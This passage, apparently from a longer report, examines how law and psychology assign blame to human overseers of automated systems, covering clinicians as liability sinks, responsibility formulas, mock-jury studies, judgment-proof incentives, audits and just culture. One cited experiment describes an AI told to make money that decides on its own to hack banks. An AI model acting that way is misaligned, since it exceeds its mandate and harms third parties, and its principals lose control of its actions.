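A similar argument in medicine is mainly about compensation. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, compare a doctor who uses AI to a heat sink, the part that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. Suppose software recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes, and the doctor can accept the recommendation or make her own decision. She may not know that the software is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, but if she accepts a bad recommendation, she may be liable for the harm.

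The argument depends on vicarious liability. Like the cyclist's lawyer in the shuttle case, a patient seeking compensation from a hospital has good reason to accuse the doctor it employs. The patient could sue the software company instead, but proving a defect in opaque software is slow and expensive. Lawton and colleagues therefore call the doctor "a softer target". The doctor could in theory ask the software company to contribute, but she would have the same trouble proving it liable, and its contract may exclude such claims.

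*Accidental injustice*, an article in the same journal, similarly predicts that courts in England and Wales would probably hold clinicians solely negligent for harm from software defects, and calls for the law to pool the risk. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, warns that a doctor could face allegations of negligence for rejecting the software's good advice and could become the liability sink for following its bad advice, according to Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck*.

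These predictions are based on the structure of the law, and none describes an actual case like that of Chawla and Chetan. They may also overstate the danger to a careful doctor, because a court could find that a competent professional would have trusted the software too. The doctor would then not be liable, but the patient might get no compensation from the hospital.

Lawton and colleagues also compare clinicians with Tesla drivers, and mention that in many collisions Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. They expect a British driver would probably still be liable. But in *Benavides*, the Florida jury also held the manufacturer liable for its own share, even though the driver was plainly at fault. It could do so because the plaintiffs had the money and evidence to prove a defect. A patient with an ordinary claim is unlikely to have the money or the evidence.

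Even when the hospital pays all the damages, the finding of negligence is against the doctor and may follow her to her next job or to her professional regulator. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians often feel responsible for harm their organisation caused, and that some suffer depression or post-traumatic stress. Clinicians can usually learn from a mistake and change how they work, which helps them recover, but this is difficult if nobody can explain why the software was wrong.

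They propose changing what the software shows the doctor. In the diabetes example, it could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, without recommending any of them. The doctor and patient would then discuss the options and decide. The doctor would still be liable, but for a decision she had really made. This would be less help to the nurse with thirty patients waiting, who needs a ranking because she has no time to discuss the options with each of them.

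## How much control an overseer has, and how people assign blame

The idea of a moral crumple zone depends on a mismatch between how much control an operator has and how much blame she gets. Researchers have tried to measure both, with engineers studying control and psychologists studying blame.

### A formula for the human share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a measure of control in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Suppose we know everything about the machine's part in a decision. If that lets us predict the outcome perfectly, the human has added nothing. If it doesn't help us at all, the human has determined the outcome alone. The formula is

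**Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)**

- Z is the action that human and machine together carry out, such as stopping a bus or letting it drive on.
- Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements of its surroundings.
- Yₐ is the machine's analysis, meaning the probability it gives to each possible situation, such as "cyclist" or "empty road".
- Yₛ is the action the machine selects.
- H(Z) is the entropy of Z, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible action. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0.
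- H(Z | …) is the uncertainty about Z that remains, on average, for someone who knows all the machine's variables.

The result lies between 0 and 1. If the machine only sounds an alarm and a person then decides, the formula simplifies to H(X | Y) ÷ H(X), where X is the person's choice and Y is whether the alarm sounded.

Suppose two supervisors, Ines and Ruth, each deal with 100 situations in which a bus might have to stop, and the software sounds an alarm in 20 of them. Ines has no camera feed and follows every alarm, while Ruth has one and sometimes disagrees with the software.

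| | Stops after an alarm (20 situations) | Stops without an alarm (80 situations) | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Ruth | 16 | 4 | 52% |

Both stop the bus in 20 situations out of 100, so H(X) is 0.7219 bits for each of them. Anyone who knows whether the alarm sounded knows what Ines did, so no uncertainty about her action remains. Ruth stops in 80% of the situations with an alarm, which leaves 0.7219 bits of uncertainty about her action, and in 5% of those without one, which leaves 0.2864 bits. The weighted average of her remaining uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.7219 + 0.8 × 0.2864 = 0.3735 bits. Dividing this by her H(X) of 0.7219 bits gives about 0.52.

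Ruth's 52% is an average over many situations and does not mean that she is 52% responsible for any one collision. It also doesn't show that her decisions were good, since a supervisor who ignored the alarms and stopped buses at random would score 100%.

Douer and Meyer applied the formula to an imaginary weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with a perfectly rational operator who knows how reliable the weapon is. If the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, the human share fell below 20%, and at more than three times as good it was close to zero. The share was higher if the operator and designers had very different priorities. With a machine three times as good, it rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when the operator's threshold of evidence for attacking was far higher or lower than the machine's. An operator who is much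 more worried than the designers about hitting civilians can therefore still have a considerable share, even if the machine is better at identifying targets.

The score was the same whether the operator had to approve each attack or could only veto it, so on this measure being in the loop is no better than being on the loop. But Douer and Meyer acknowledge that this result depends on leaving time out of the model. An attack that needs approval can't proceed until the operator acts, whereas the shuttle supervisor's veto has no effect after four seconds.

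Real people are less rational than the imaginary operator. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with the help of an automated aid. The formula's predictions correlated strongly with how much participants contributed and how responsible they felt. The exception was participants who were bad at the task and had a much better aid. They relied on the aid too little and so took on too much responsibility, which made the results worse.

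### An operator with no influence

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the formula to an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk containers. When a sensor reports that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a short circuit makes a sensor report a full container as empty, and if the operator believes the report and flushes the container, the detergent ruins the milk.

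Operators thought they could correctly remember whether a container was empty nine times out of ten. The alerts were right 99.975% of the time, so even when an operator suspects a false alert, the probability that the container is empty is about 99.8%. Climbing up to look costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was right, while flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels. When an operator has doubts, the expected cost is about 748 shekels for checking and 11 for flushing, so the best policy is to flush after every alert. An operator who follows this policy, or whose employer prescribes it, has a causal responsibility of zero.

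The researchers then described three incidents to five people at the factory, each with a different job. In one incident, the operator obeyed a false alert and destroyed 2,000 litres of milk. The operator who answered thought this mostly correct. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the finance chief and quality manager gave similar ratings. In another incident, the operator doubted an alert, climbed up to check and found it was right. The shift supervisor, the finance chief and a production worker considered the operator responsible for that loss too, so an operator at this factory could apparently be blamed either for trusting an alert or for checking it.

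As Douer and colleagues say, five opinions are anecdotal. The managers also had a point about the ruined milk. The shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full container normally lasts four hours. Asking would have taken almost no effort, but the calculation covers only flushing and climbing, not asking.

### Duty, foresight and accepting the job

"Causal responsibility" is narrower in this formula than in Porter and colleagues' scheme. The operator's button press was one of the causes of the ruined milk, since without it the detergent would have stayed in the pipes, but the formula measures only what the operator added to the machine's information and choices.

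It also leaves out duty. Ines scores zero because she has no cameras. If Ruth watched films instead of her cameras and obeyed every alarm, she would score zero too. The score excuses Ines, but it would be evidence that Ruth had neglected her job. We can distinguish the two cases by comparing what each supervisor contributed with what a diligent person in the same job could have contributed. If even a diligent person could have contributed almost nothing, the employer has created a job in which supervision has little effect.

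The formula also omits what a person could foresee and whether she chose the risk. The dairy's managers knew that a sensor failed about once a month, and somebody decided to accept that risk. A manager who puts a fleet of buses on the road likewise chooses to accept a risk, though he may have no influence on any particular turn a bus makes.

For courts, an average over many events is of limited use anyway. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore added two measures for a single past event. One compares what the person should have believed, given all the information she had, with what she would have believed from the machine's information alone and from her own alone. The closer her belief should have been to the machine's, the smaller her share. The other measures how reasonable her action was:

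**Reasonableness = e^U(chosen action) ÷ e^U(best action)**

Here U is the expected benefit, given what she knew at the time. The best action scores 1 and worse ones score less.

Much like a negligence court, this measure judges the operator by the information she had, not by the outcome. But the score depends on the scale used for costs. An operator who climbs up to check a doubtful alert gives up about 737 shekels on average. That decision scores 0.48 if we count in thousands of shekels, which sounds defensible, but less than 0.001 if we count in hundreds. An expert witness would have to justify the choice of scale before the score could be interpreted.

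### Whether overseers can step in

The formula describes an operator who never tires, but drivers of partly automated cars do. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) reviews research showing that people who supervise a car for long periods lose track of the road and of what the car is doing. They need time to catch up, which they may not have in an emergency. Minds also wander during monotonous tasks, so keeping phones out of the car would not solve the problem.

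Designers can respond by narrowing the overseer's choices. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, participants had seven seconds to choose from a list of six responses. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six available or blocked all but four, two or one. It never blocked the correct response. In the last flight, the drone crashed whatever participants did.

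People with a single option chose more accurately and faster than the others, but felt less responsible. They did not hold the developer more responsible instead. People with two options did no better than those with six, and felt about as responsible.

This result is awkward for anyone who requires human oversight in order to have both safety and a responsible person, because performance improved only when the human had nothing left to decide. Faas and colleagues point out that it also gives companies a temptation: a designer could leave a second button on the screen that no sensible person would press, so that the overseer has a choice in name only. They think nobody should count this as effective oversight. The participants were not trained overseers and nobody could get hurt, so the experiment is better evidence about how choice affects the feeling of responsibility than about how well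 professionals perform.

### Whom people blame after a crash

The best-known experiments on blame come from Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*. In the first, 786 Americans read about a car with a main driver and a second driver who could intervene. Either could be a human or a machine. In one version both made a mistake: the main driver kept going towards a pedestrian, the other failed to intervene, and the pedestrian died. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. The averages were:

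| Main driver | Second driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of second driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | 57 | 73 |
| Human | Human | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Machine | 68 | 69 |

The machine got less blame when it shared the car with a human, whichever of them was the main driver. If only one driver made a mistake, that driver's blame score was between 81 and 87, whether human or machine. So people were quite willing to blame a machine, but less so when there was also a human to blame. Participants did not think machines were less competent, so perceived competence cannot explain the difference.

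A second experiment, with 779 people, included a fully autonomous car that hit the pedestrian. Adding a human overseer who failed to intervene reduced the blame score for the car and its maker from 76 to 60. The difference in blame between humans and machines disappeared in a third experiment, where the car had to hit either one person or five, so it may not apply when people disagree about the right choice.

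These answers date from 2017, when few people had seen a driverless car. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, later found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation. This seems to contradict the earlier answers, but Franklin and colleagues compared an automated vehicle with a human driving a car, while Awad and colleagues asked how people divide blame within one car. People may blame a machine more harshly when it drives alone than when a human shares the controls.

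Beckers and colleagues tested whether people take the driver's limits into account. They told 250 participants about a partly automated car that suddenly required the driver to take over. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. There were five versions, with 50 participants each. In one, the driver was attentive. In the other four, he was distracted for either a short or a longer period, either by choice (looking for a podcast, say) or because his mind had wandered.

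Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but they did not hold him less responsible or shift any responsibility to the manufacturer. They held a driver whose mind had wandered about as responsible as one who had chosen to read the news. On a 100-point scale, the manufacturer's responsibility rating was an estimated 56 points lower than the driver's. An attentive driver had been doing his job, but participants rated him only about ten points lower than a distracted one.

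This may be partly reasonable, since a driver who reads the news is to blame for being unable to react. Participants were also asked about "responsibility" in general, so some may have meant that taking over was the driver's job. Neither point explains why they held the attentive driver so responsible.

### Supervisors and commanders

Calling somebody a supervisor can be enough to make people blame them. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) gave 3,315 Americans a story from medicine or war in which an AI program, a robot or a human caused harm. The story described this agent as either "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous". Participants then rated the agent and everyone connected with it on a four-point scale.

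People judged the supervisor of a supervised machine more responsible, more aware of what it was doing and more deserving of punishment than the supervisor of an autonomous one. The effect was reversed for everyone else connected with the machine, such as its manufacturer. It is reasonable to expect more from someone whose job is to supervise, but a company can apparently shift blame from itself to an employee by describing its product as "supervised", without giving the employee any more control.

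The participants also wanted to punish the automated agents, although they doubted that punishment would deter them or give anyone justice. Automated agents averaged 1.48 for responsibility, compared with 2.34 for humans.

When a scenario has no supervisor, people may blame whoever sent the machine. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) used Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers to survey 103 people in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Half the participants considered a version in which a general had sent out a human pilot, and the rest considered one in which the general had sent out an AI.

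In all three countries, participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, and held the general more responsible if he had sent the AI than if he had sent the human. The increase for the general was 0.58 standard deviations in the United States, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany, which are medium-sized effects. The average responsibility assigned to the pilot and general together hardly changed. People seem to want to assign a certain amount of responsibility, and divide it among whoever is available. Kneer and Christen see this as support for Danaher's retribution gap, but they asked about responsibility, not punishment, so the support is indirect. The study also covered only rich, industrialised countries.

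Blame also depends on what a person or machine visibly does. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told the other to make money, and the other decided on its own to hack banks. Participants blamed the hacker more, whether it was the human or the AI.

This should help a shuttle supervisor, since the bus itself made the turn. But the studies of shared driving suggest that people also see her failure to press the button as a visible act, even if pressing it would have done little.

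### Following the machine's advice

An overseer can also be blamed for overruling a machine. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults to imagine themselves as jurors in a malpractice case. A doctor had consulted an AI system about a cancer patient's chemotherapy, and the patient was harmed. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7:

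| Dose the patient received | Doctor agreed with the AI | Doctor overruled the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Agreeing with the machine raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. The effect is modest, and all four averages are on the favourable side of the scale. Among 1,358 German adults, the effect was smaller for the standard dose and almost absent for the unusual one. The researchers also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The doctors rated a colleague who rejected standard advice lower than one who accepted it, much as the American laypeople did.

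A cautious doctor might decide that agreeing with the system is safer. If she always agrees, her share of responsibility under Douer and Meyer's formula falls to zero, and the hospital is paying for an overseer who adds nothing.

### What juries do with the machine's share

A jury cannot order software to pay, so jurors who blame an AI have to assign its share of the fault elsewhere. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. The participants first divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. Of those who passed an attention check, 36% gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked all the participants to divide the fault again.

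Three participants had given identical answers about a leaked manuscript, and then went separate ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One increased everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One moved fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

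In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. This figure includes people who only scaled up the other shares in proportion. In 27%, the victim or user received more blame than scaling would explain. The 27% figure is better evidence of misplaced blame, because people who scale up every share have not changed their view of how much blame each human deserves relative to the others.

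The consequences depend on the law. If the victim lost $100,000 and the law simply deducts the victim's share of the fault, raising that share from 10% to 25% costs the victim $15,000. In American states that still bar any victim who was at all at fault, even a 10% share would mean no compensation. When the researchers explained such rules and showed participants what each verdict would pay, few changed their answers enough to cross a threshold. An earlier comparison of American states, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, suggests that real juries sometimes avoid putting a victim over the threshold, but it would be unwise to rely on jurors to correct a harsh rule.

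Nguyen and colleagues suggest that anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI should be jointly and severally liable, meaning that a victim could claim the full damages from any one of them. That would help victims if the user had no money. It could be disastrous for an overseer, because she could have to pay all the damages even if a jury found her only 1% at fault. The rule would need an exception for employees.

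### What this means for laws that name the payer

Awad and colleagues expected juries to be too lenient with carmakers, and concluded that safety regulation should not be left to lawsuits. The *Benavides* verdict against Tesla is a counterexample, but that case was unusually well funded. In an ordinary case, the defence could at least call an expert to tell jurors how many seconds the overseer had and what she could see that the software could not. This may not be enough, since participants in the research by Beckers and colleagues understood the driver's difficulty and still blamed him.

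A statute that names the payer in advance avoids much of the problem, because the cyclist gets his money whatever anyone thinks of the supervisor. But public opinion about blame can still affect compensation through the statute's exceptions. Under the British rules on self-driving cars, for instance, the victim's carelessness can reduce the compensation, and some of the mock jurors assigned the machine's share of the blame to the victim.

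The exceptions to the overseer's own protection matter just as much. If she loses that protection for gross negligence, the result depends on how bad her lapse looks to a judge or jury after somebody has been hurt. The oil pollution convention's test of knowing recklessness leaves much less room for hindsight, because a supervisor who trusted an alarm that had always worked did not know it was about to fail.

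## What holds an overseer to the task when others pay for the harm

Overseers who are protected from claims may take less care because somebody else pays for the harm. If the shuttle company compensates every injured cyclist and nobody can recover the money from the supervisor, she pays nothing for a collision. How much this matters depends on how much more careful the threat of a lawsuit would have made overseers.

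### How much care personal liability buys

Economists call people "judgment-proof" if they cannot pay the full amount they are liable for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person treats such an accident like one that does $30,000 of harm, because either would take everything they have. They therefore take too little care, and may take up dangerous activities that they would avoid if they had to pay in full.

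In Shavell's model, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × L

where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss. A person who can lose only her assets, y, minimises x + p(x) × y instead. If y is much smaller than L, she will stop taking precautions long before society would want her to.

Suppose that paying attention costs the shuttle supervisor the equivalent of €100 per shift in effort and boredom. If she watches the screens, the chance of a serious collision is 1 in 100,000 per shift, and if she does not, it is 5 in 100,000. Such a collision does €5 million of harm. Her attention lowers the probability by 4 in 100,000, so its value to society is

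4/100,000 × €5,000,000 = **€200 per shift**

This is twice what it costs her. But she has only €50,000, so if she is strictly liable, the value of her attention to her is

4/100,000 × €50,000 = **€2 per shift**

Fault liability gives the overseer a slightly stronger incentive than strict liability because, as Shavell points out, a careful person escapes liability altogether instead of only making it less likely. In his model, her attention would be worth €2.50 under fault liability. She would need assets of €2.5 million for strict liability alone to give her enough reason to watch.

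A statute that protects her from claims therefore removes about €2 of incentive from a task that requires an incentive of €100. The critics are right that she has too little reason to stay attentive, but letting the cyclist sue her would hardly change that. Their objection is stronger for minor damage, such as a dented car, because she could pay for it in full.

The calculation assumes that she is risk-neutral, meaning that she minds a 1% chance of losing €10,000 as much as losing €100 for certain. Most people would mind a chance of losing all their savings more than that. In *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, Friehe (2007) shows that under strict liability, some risk-averse people who could not pay in full spend more on care than some who could. But even if the supervisor minded the loss ten times as much as the calculation assumes, her attention would be worth only €20 to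 her. The model also leaves out her conscience, and many supervisors would watch the screens simply because they do not want anyone to get hurt.

### Penalising inattention directly

The company could instead review the recordings of 5% of shifts, chosen at random, and impose a penalty of €2,000, such as a lost bonus, whenever they show that she was not watching. Her attention would then be worth 5% × €2,000 = €100 to her. This equals its cost, so the company would need a slightly higher penalty or a few more checks to make watching the better choice for her.

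An inattentive supervisor could expect to be found out about once in 20 shifts, but to have a serious collision only once in 20,000. She can also afford to pay €2,000, whereas most of a €5 million judgment would mean nothing to her. The following table compares the arrangements:

| Arrangement | Value of her attention to her, per shift |
|---|---|
| She is strictly liable for collisions | €2 |
| She is liable only if she was careless | €2.50 |
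| The company pays and nobody checks on her | €0 |
| The company pays and audits 5% of shifts, with a €2,000 penalty | €100 |
| The same audit detects only half of all inattention | €50 |

Recordings can easily show that she was watching a film, but not that her mind was elsewhere while she looked at the screens. If an audit detects only half of all inattention, the company has to double the penalty or the number of audits. Penalizing attentive supervisors by mistake is worse. If the audit also wrongly finds one attentive supervisor in ten inattentive, attention lowers her chance of a penalty in an audited shift by only 40 percentage points, and the penalty has to rise to €5,000 to keep her attention worth €100. A supervisor who always watches would then lose an average of €25 per shift to undeserved penalties.

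Better tests would help. The company could occasionally show a recorded hazard on one of the screens and time her response. The watch alarm on a ship's bridge works similarly.

A penalty does not help when the overseer's task is impossible or takes more effort than it is worth. If watching six buses closely for a whole shift took €300 worth of effort and saved only €200, the company should give her fewer buses or buy software that does not depend on her.

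If the company pays for collisions, it also has good reason to pay for the audits, since the overseer's attention saves it €200 per shift. Reviewing one shift in twenty at €300 per review would cost an average of only €15 per shift. Holding the company liable for harm its overseer causes is a form of vicarious liability, which Shavell suggests as one remedy for the judgment-proof problem, provided that the party who pays has assets and can control the person who causes the harm.

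Insurance can weaken this incentive. Shavell shows that if injurers must buy full liability insurance and the insurer cannot observe how careful they are, they take no care. If the insurer can observe their care and sets the premium accordingly, they take the right amount. The Soviet Union barred liability insurance, apparently because it feared that insured people would be careless. Less drastically, the shuttle company's insurer could ask for the audit results before setting the premium, or make the company pay the first part of every claim.

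### Licences, dismissal and offences of neglect

An overseer who neglects the task can face an employer's penalty. Like a ship's master, the overseer can also be dismissed, lose a licence, or be prosecuted for an offence that doesn't require an accident.

Losing a licence can be a stronger threat than losing a lawsuit. If a suspension would cost the supervisor €20,000 in lost wages, checking one shift in 200 would give her an expected loss of €100 for each shift she neglects. Prison can deter even someone who owns nothing, so Shavell recommends considering criminal liability, though he adds that it is costly for society to impose. Safety regulation can also help, but only if the regulator knows which precautions to require.

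His case for these sanctions is theoretical, and he offers no measurements of how much more careful they make people. The calculation suggests that severe sanctions do little without checks. Uber had a camera pointing at its safety drivers but rarely looked at the footage, so a driver who watched television was unlikely to be caught unless somebody died.

Dismissal is quick and needs no court, but the company controls it and may have its own mistakes to hide. If it fires the supervisor after the collision and leaves her successor to oversee six buses, it has punished one person without making another collision much less likely.

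### When fear of punishment keeps people quiet

A supervisor who has avoided a collision may have learned something the company needs to know, such as that the software is slow to notice bicycles beside a bus stop. If reporting it could cost her €2,000, she has good reason to say nothing. Aviation addresses this problem with "just culture", the principle that people should be able to report honest mistakes without punishment, while deliberate violations and gross negligence remain punishable.

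Denmark changed its law because people were not reporting cases in which aircraft came too close to each other. They feared for their careers and feared legal consequences, according to Flight International's *Eurocontrol*. The new system, which began in August 2001, made reporting compulsory, barred the authorities from disclosing reports, and prevented prosecutions based on a person's own report.

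Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003), a paper for an international aviation conference, says that reports about flight operations rose by more than 75%. In 2002 the aviation authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds. About a quarter concerned air traffic control, and many of these were of a type nobody had reported before. The reports revealed many situations in which an aircraft or vehicle might have wrongly ended up on a runway, and the authority and the companies involved took action.

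These figures are encouraging, but they do not show how much of the increase came from protecting people who report, because failing to report became illegal at the same time. They also count reports, not accidents. Some evidence that protection matters comes from Dekker and Laursen (2007), who write in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* that reporting falls sharply or stops when court proceedings threaten to expose people who have used a confidential system.

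Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, has warned that prosecutions create a "don't get caught" culture, the aviation journalist Moxon reported. It cited a 1998 incident at Amsterdam in which a Delta Air Lines crew taking off in poor visibility spotted a Boeing 747 and had to abandon the take-off. *Procedural justice for all*, a study of how aviation workers in Europe view such legal risks, mentions a maintenance engineer who spent eight years in a legal battle over who was accountable.

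The Danish system still punished people who kept silent about their mistakes, but it protected those who reported them. The shuttle company could do the same by requiring its supervisor to report every near miss and promising not to use her reports against her. It could still audit randomly chosen shifts.

If the promise gave her complete immunity for anything she reported, she could watch films all afternoon and file a report at the end of the shift. But it would be worthless if every report led the company to search the recordings for something to punish. A reasonable compromise is to audit shifts at random, whether or not she has reported anything, and to let the company use only what it finds in the recordings. After a serious collision, investigators will look at the recordings anyway, but they may still need her to explain what she was thinking. The British limit on using her interview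 answers in a criminal trial makes it easier for her to do so.

### Answering for a harm without being at fault

People hurt in an accident may want an explanation too. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a person who oversees an AI agent owes them one even if she has done nothing wrong.

In Baum and colleagues' main example, the head of a research group uses an agent to handle her correspondence. The agent deals with dozens of items an hour, so approving each one would defeat the purpose of using it. She sets out in advance what the agent is for, what it may do by itself, what it should consider and when it must consult her. Afterwards she inspects its records and revises her instructions. Baum and colleagues regard this work as the overseer's duty, and judge her by how well she does it rather than by whether she could have stopped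 a particular message.

Suppose the agent declines so many meetings that one of her students no longer gets any supervision. The student can demand an answer from her. She might *justify* what happened by showing that the agent was right to put more urgent work first. She might *excuse* it by admitting that her instructions should have given students priority and explaining why she could not reasonably have foreseen the problem. If she can do neither, she may deserve blame. Baum and colleagues call this duty to answer "strict moral answerability" because, like strict liability, it does not depend on fault.

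They consider an objection from the philosopher David Shoemaker, who holds that a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did. If the harm was unforeseeable, she had no such opportunity. Following Kiener, whose earlier work on answerability and blame was discussed with the blank check, they reply that she had an opportunity beforehand, when she could take precautions against harm of that type.

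This is convincing for the researcher, who chose to use the agent and wrote its instructions. It applies less well to the shuttle supervisor, who did neither. She can answer for how she watched the screens, but the manager should answer for the number of buses and the conditions in which they run. Baum and colleagues allow for this, since they deny that responsibility is a fixed quantity to be divided. The developer and the user of an agent can each owe the student a full answer, so neither can refuse to give one because the other is also responsible.

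Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay compensation. They also acknowledge that instructions and inspection records can become "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing what the system does. Random audits would make such theatre harder, and the records an overseer needs to explain herself are largely those an auditor would want to see. Their argument is philosophical, so it does not show whether the prospect of facing the student would make the researcher read those records more carefully.

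### Whether an explanation is enough

Much of the evidence about what injured people want comes from medicine. Crocker, Cromwell and colleagues (2025) surveyed 10,064 people in Britain for *Patient-reported harm from NHS treatment or care*. Of these, 9.7% said that National Health Service treatment, or lack of access to it, had harmed them in the previous three years. Among those who reported harm, 44.4% wanted treatment or care to put it right, and 34.8% wanted an explanation. Only 17% made a formal complaint, and 2.1% claimed financial compensation.

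Far more of them wanted an explanation than went on to claim money. But the survey covered many kinds of harm, some mild, and British patients can usually get further treatment without paying. A cyclist who cannot work for six months may care much more about money. *Complaints handling in hospitals* cites research in which two thirds of the patients who had sued their doctor wanted financial compensation.

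How people explain what happened also matters. An Irish patient advocate quoted in *Understanding what shapes patient and family experience of the open disclosure process* said that nearly everyone wanted an acknowledgement of what had happened, and generally a sincere apology instead of "we're sorry you felt…". *The views and experiences of patients and health-care professionals*, a review of earlier research, found that some patients also wanted to know what the hospital had done to correct the problem. A supervisor would struggle to tell the cyclist this unless the company told her, and the company might not want her to speak to him at all. In *Humanising processes after harm part 2*, most patients and families found that the staff who had treated them stopped communicating because of organisational policy, which added to the harm.

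According to *How does law and policy support providers of NHS healthcare in England*, health providers have a statutory duty of candour, which includes apologising after serious safety incidents, and official guidance states that an apology is not an admission of liability. The guidance is meant to remove one reason for staying silent. Openness may also save money, since *Understanding the factors that shape patient choices in bringing a claim* found that patients were less likely to sue if the provider had been honest and apologised. A similar rule for driverless buses would let the supervisor tell the cyclist what she saw without first asking a lawyer.

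### The retribution gap

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that when someone is harmed, people look for a culprit who deserves to suffer in return. As robots do more, they will cause more of the harm. He expects, for reasons much like Matthias's and Sparrow's, that often neither the robots nor their makers will deserve punishment, so the desire for retribution will have no proper target.

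Danaher thinks that gaps in compensation are comparatively easy to close, through strict liability, vicarious liability or a public insurance fund. A legislator can use these to decide who owes money, but not who deserves to suffer. People may also be unsatisfied when a company pays, even if the company did wrong. Danaher notes that after the 2008 financial crisis there were widespread calls to punish individual bankers, not just to fine or dissolve their banks.

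He considers making senior managers answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops, but a rule strict enough to guarantee that somebody is punished will sometimes punish a person who does not deserve it. The United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

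Danaher accepts that if nobody deserves punishment, then nobody has escaped it, but worries about what happens when people's desire for retribution goes unsatisfied. They may find a scapegoat, or lose respect for a legal system that seems to let wrongdoers go. An overseer is an obvious candidate for scapegoat because she is an identifiable human who was supposed to be watching. Danaher also sees an opportunity for people who want the law to be based less on retribution and more on preventing harm.

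In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) replies that the desire for retribution is poor evidence that retribution is right. On this view, anger at wrongdoers evolved because punishing them had useful effects, such as deterring others, so people would feel that punishment was valuable in itself whether or not it was. Kraaijeveld concludes that we should learn to control the desire for retribution when nobody is to blame, much as we should control our unconscious biases.

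The conclusion is right even for someone who rejects the evolutionary argument, because people who believe in retribution also think it wrong to punish the innocent. But the anger will not disappear because it is unjustified. Kraaijeveld mentions that after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. According to Lima and colleagues, another critic, Sætra, argues that a conflict between people's intuitions and the law is dangerous only if it destabilises legal and moral institutions. The attacks near Phoenix were not that serious.

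Punishing a substitute may also not satisfy anyone. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, discuss a proposal to name a "responsible person" who would be punished for an AI's crimes. They cite the argument that victims cannot choose to be satisfied when someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering is punished. They also describe an experiment in which people gave up some of their own money to reduce the reward of a computer program that had treated them unfairly, and later recognised that money meant nothing to the program. Ungless and colleagues stress that very little research exists on what would satisfy people after an AI has harmed them.

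Penalties for neglecting the task can meet part of the demand for punishment, but only when there was neglect. They also do not vary with the severity of the harm. If the supervisor was watching a film, the audit costs her €2,000 whether the bus hit nobody or killed a child. This helps keep her attentive, because the penalty does not depend on luck, but the child's parents would probably find it insulting. If her neglect was serious enough to be a crime, a prosecutor can seek a heavier punishment. But if she was watching properly and pressed the button without being able to prevent the harm, she should not be punished, however much the parents may want it.
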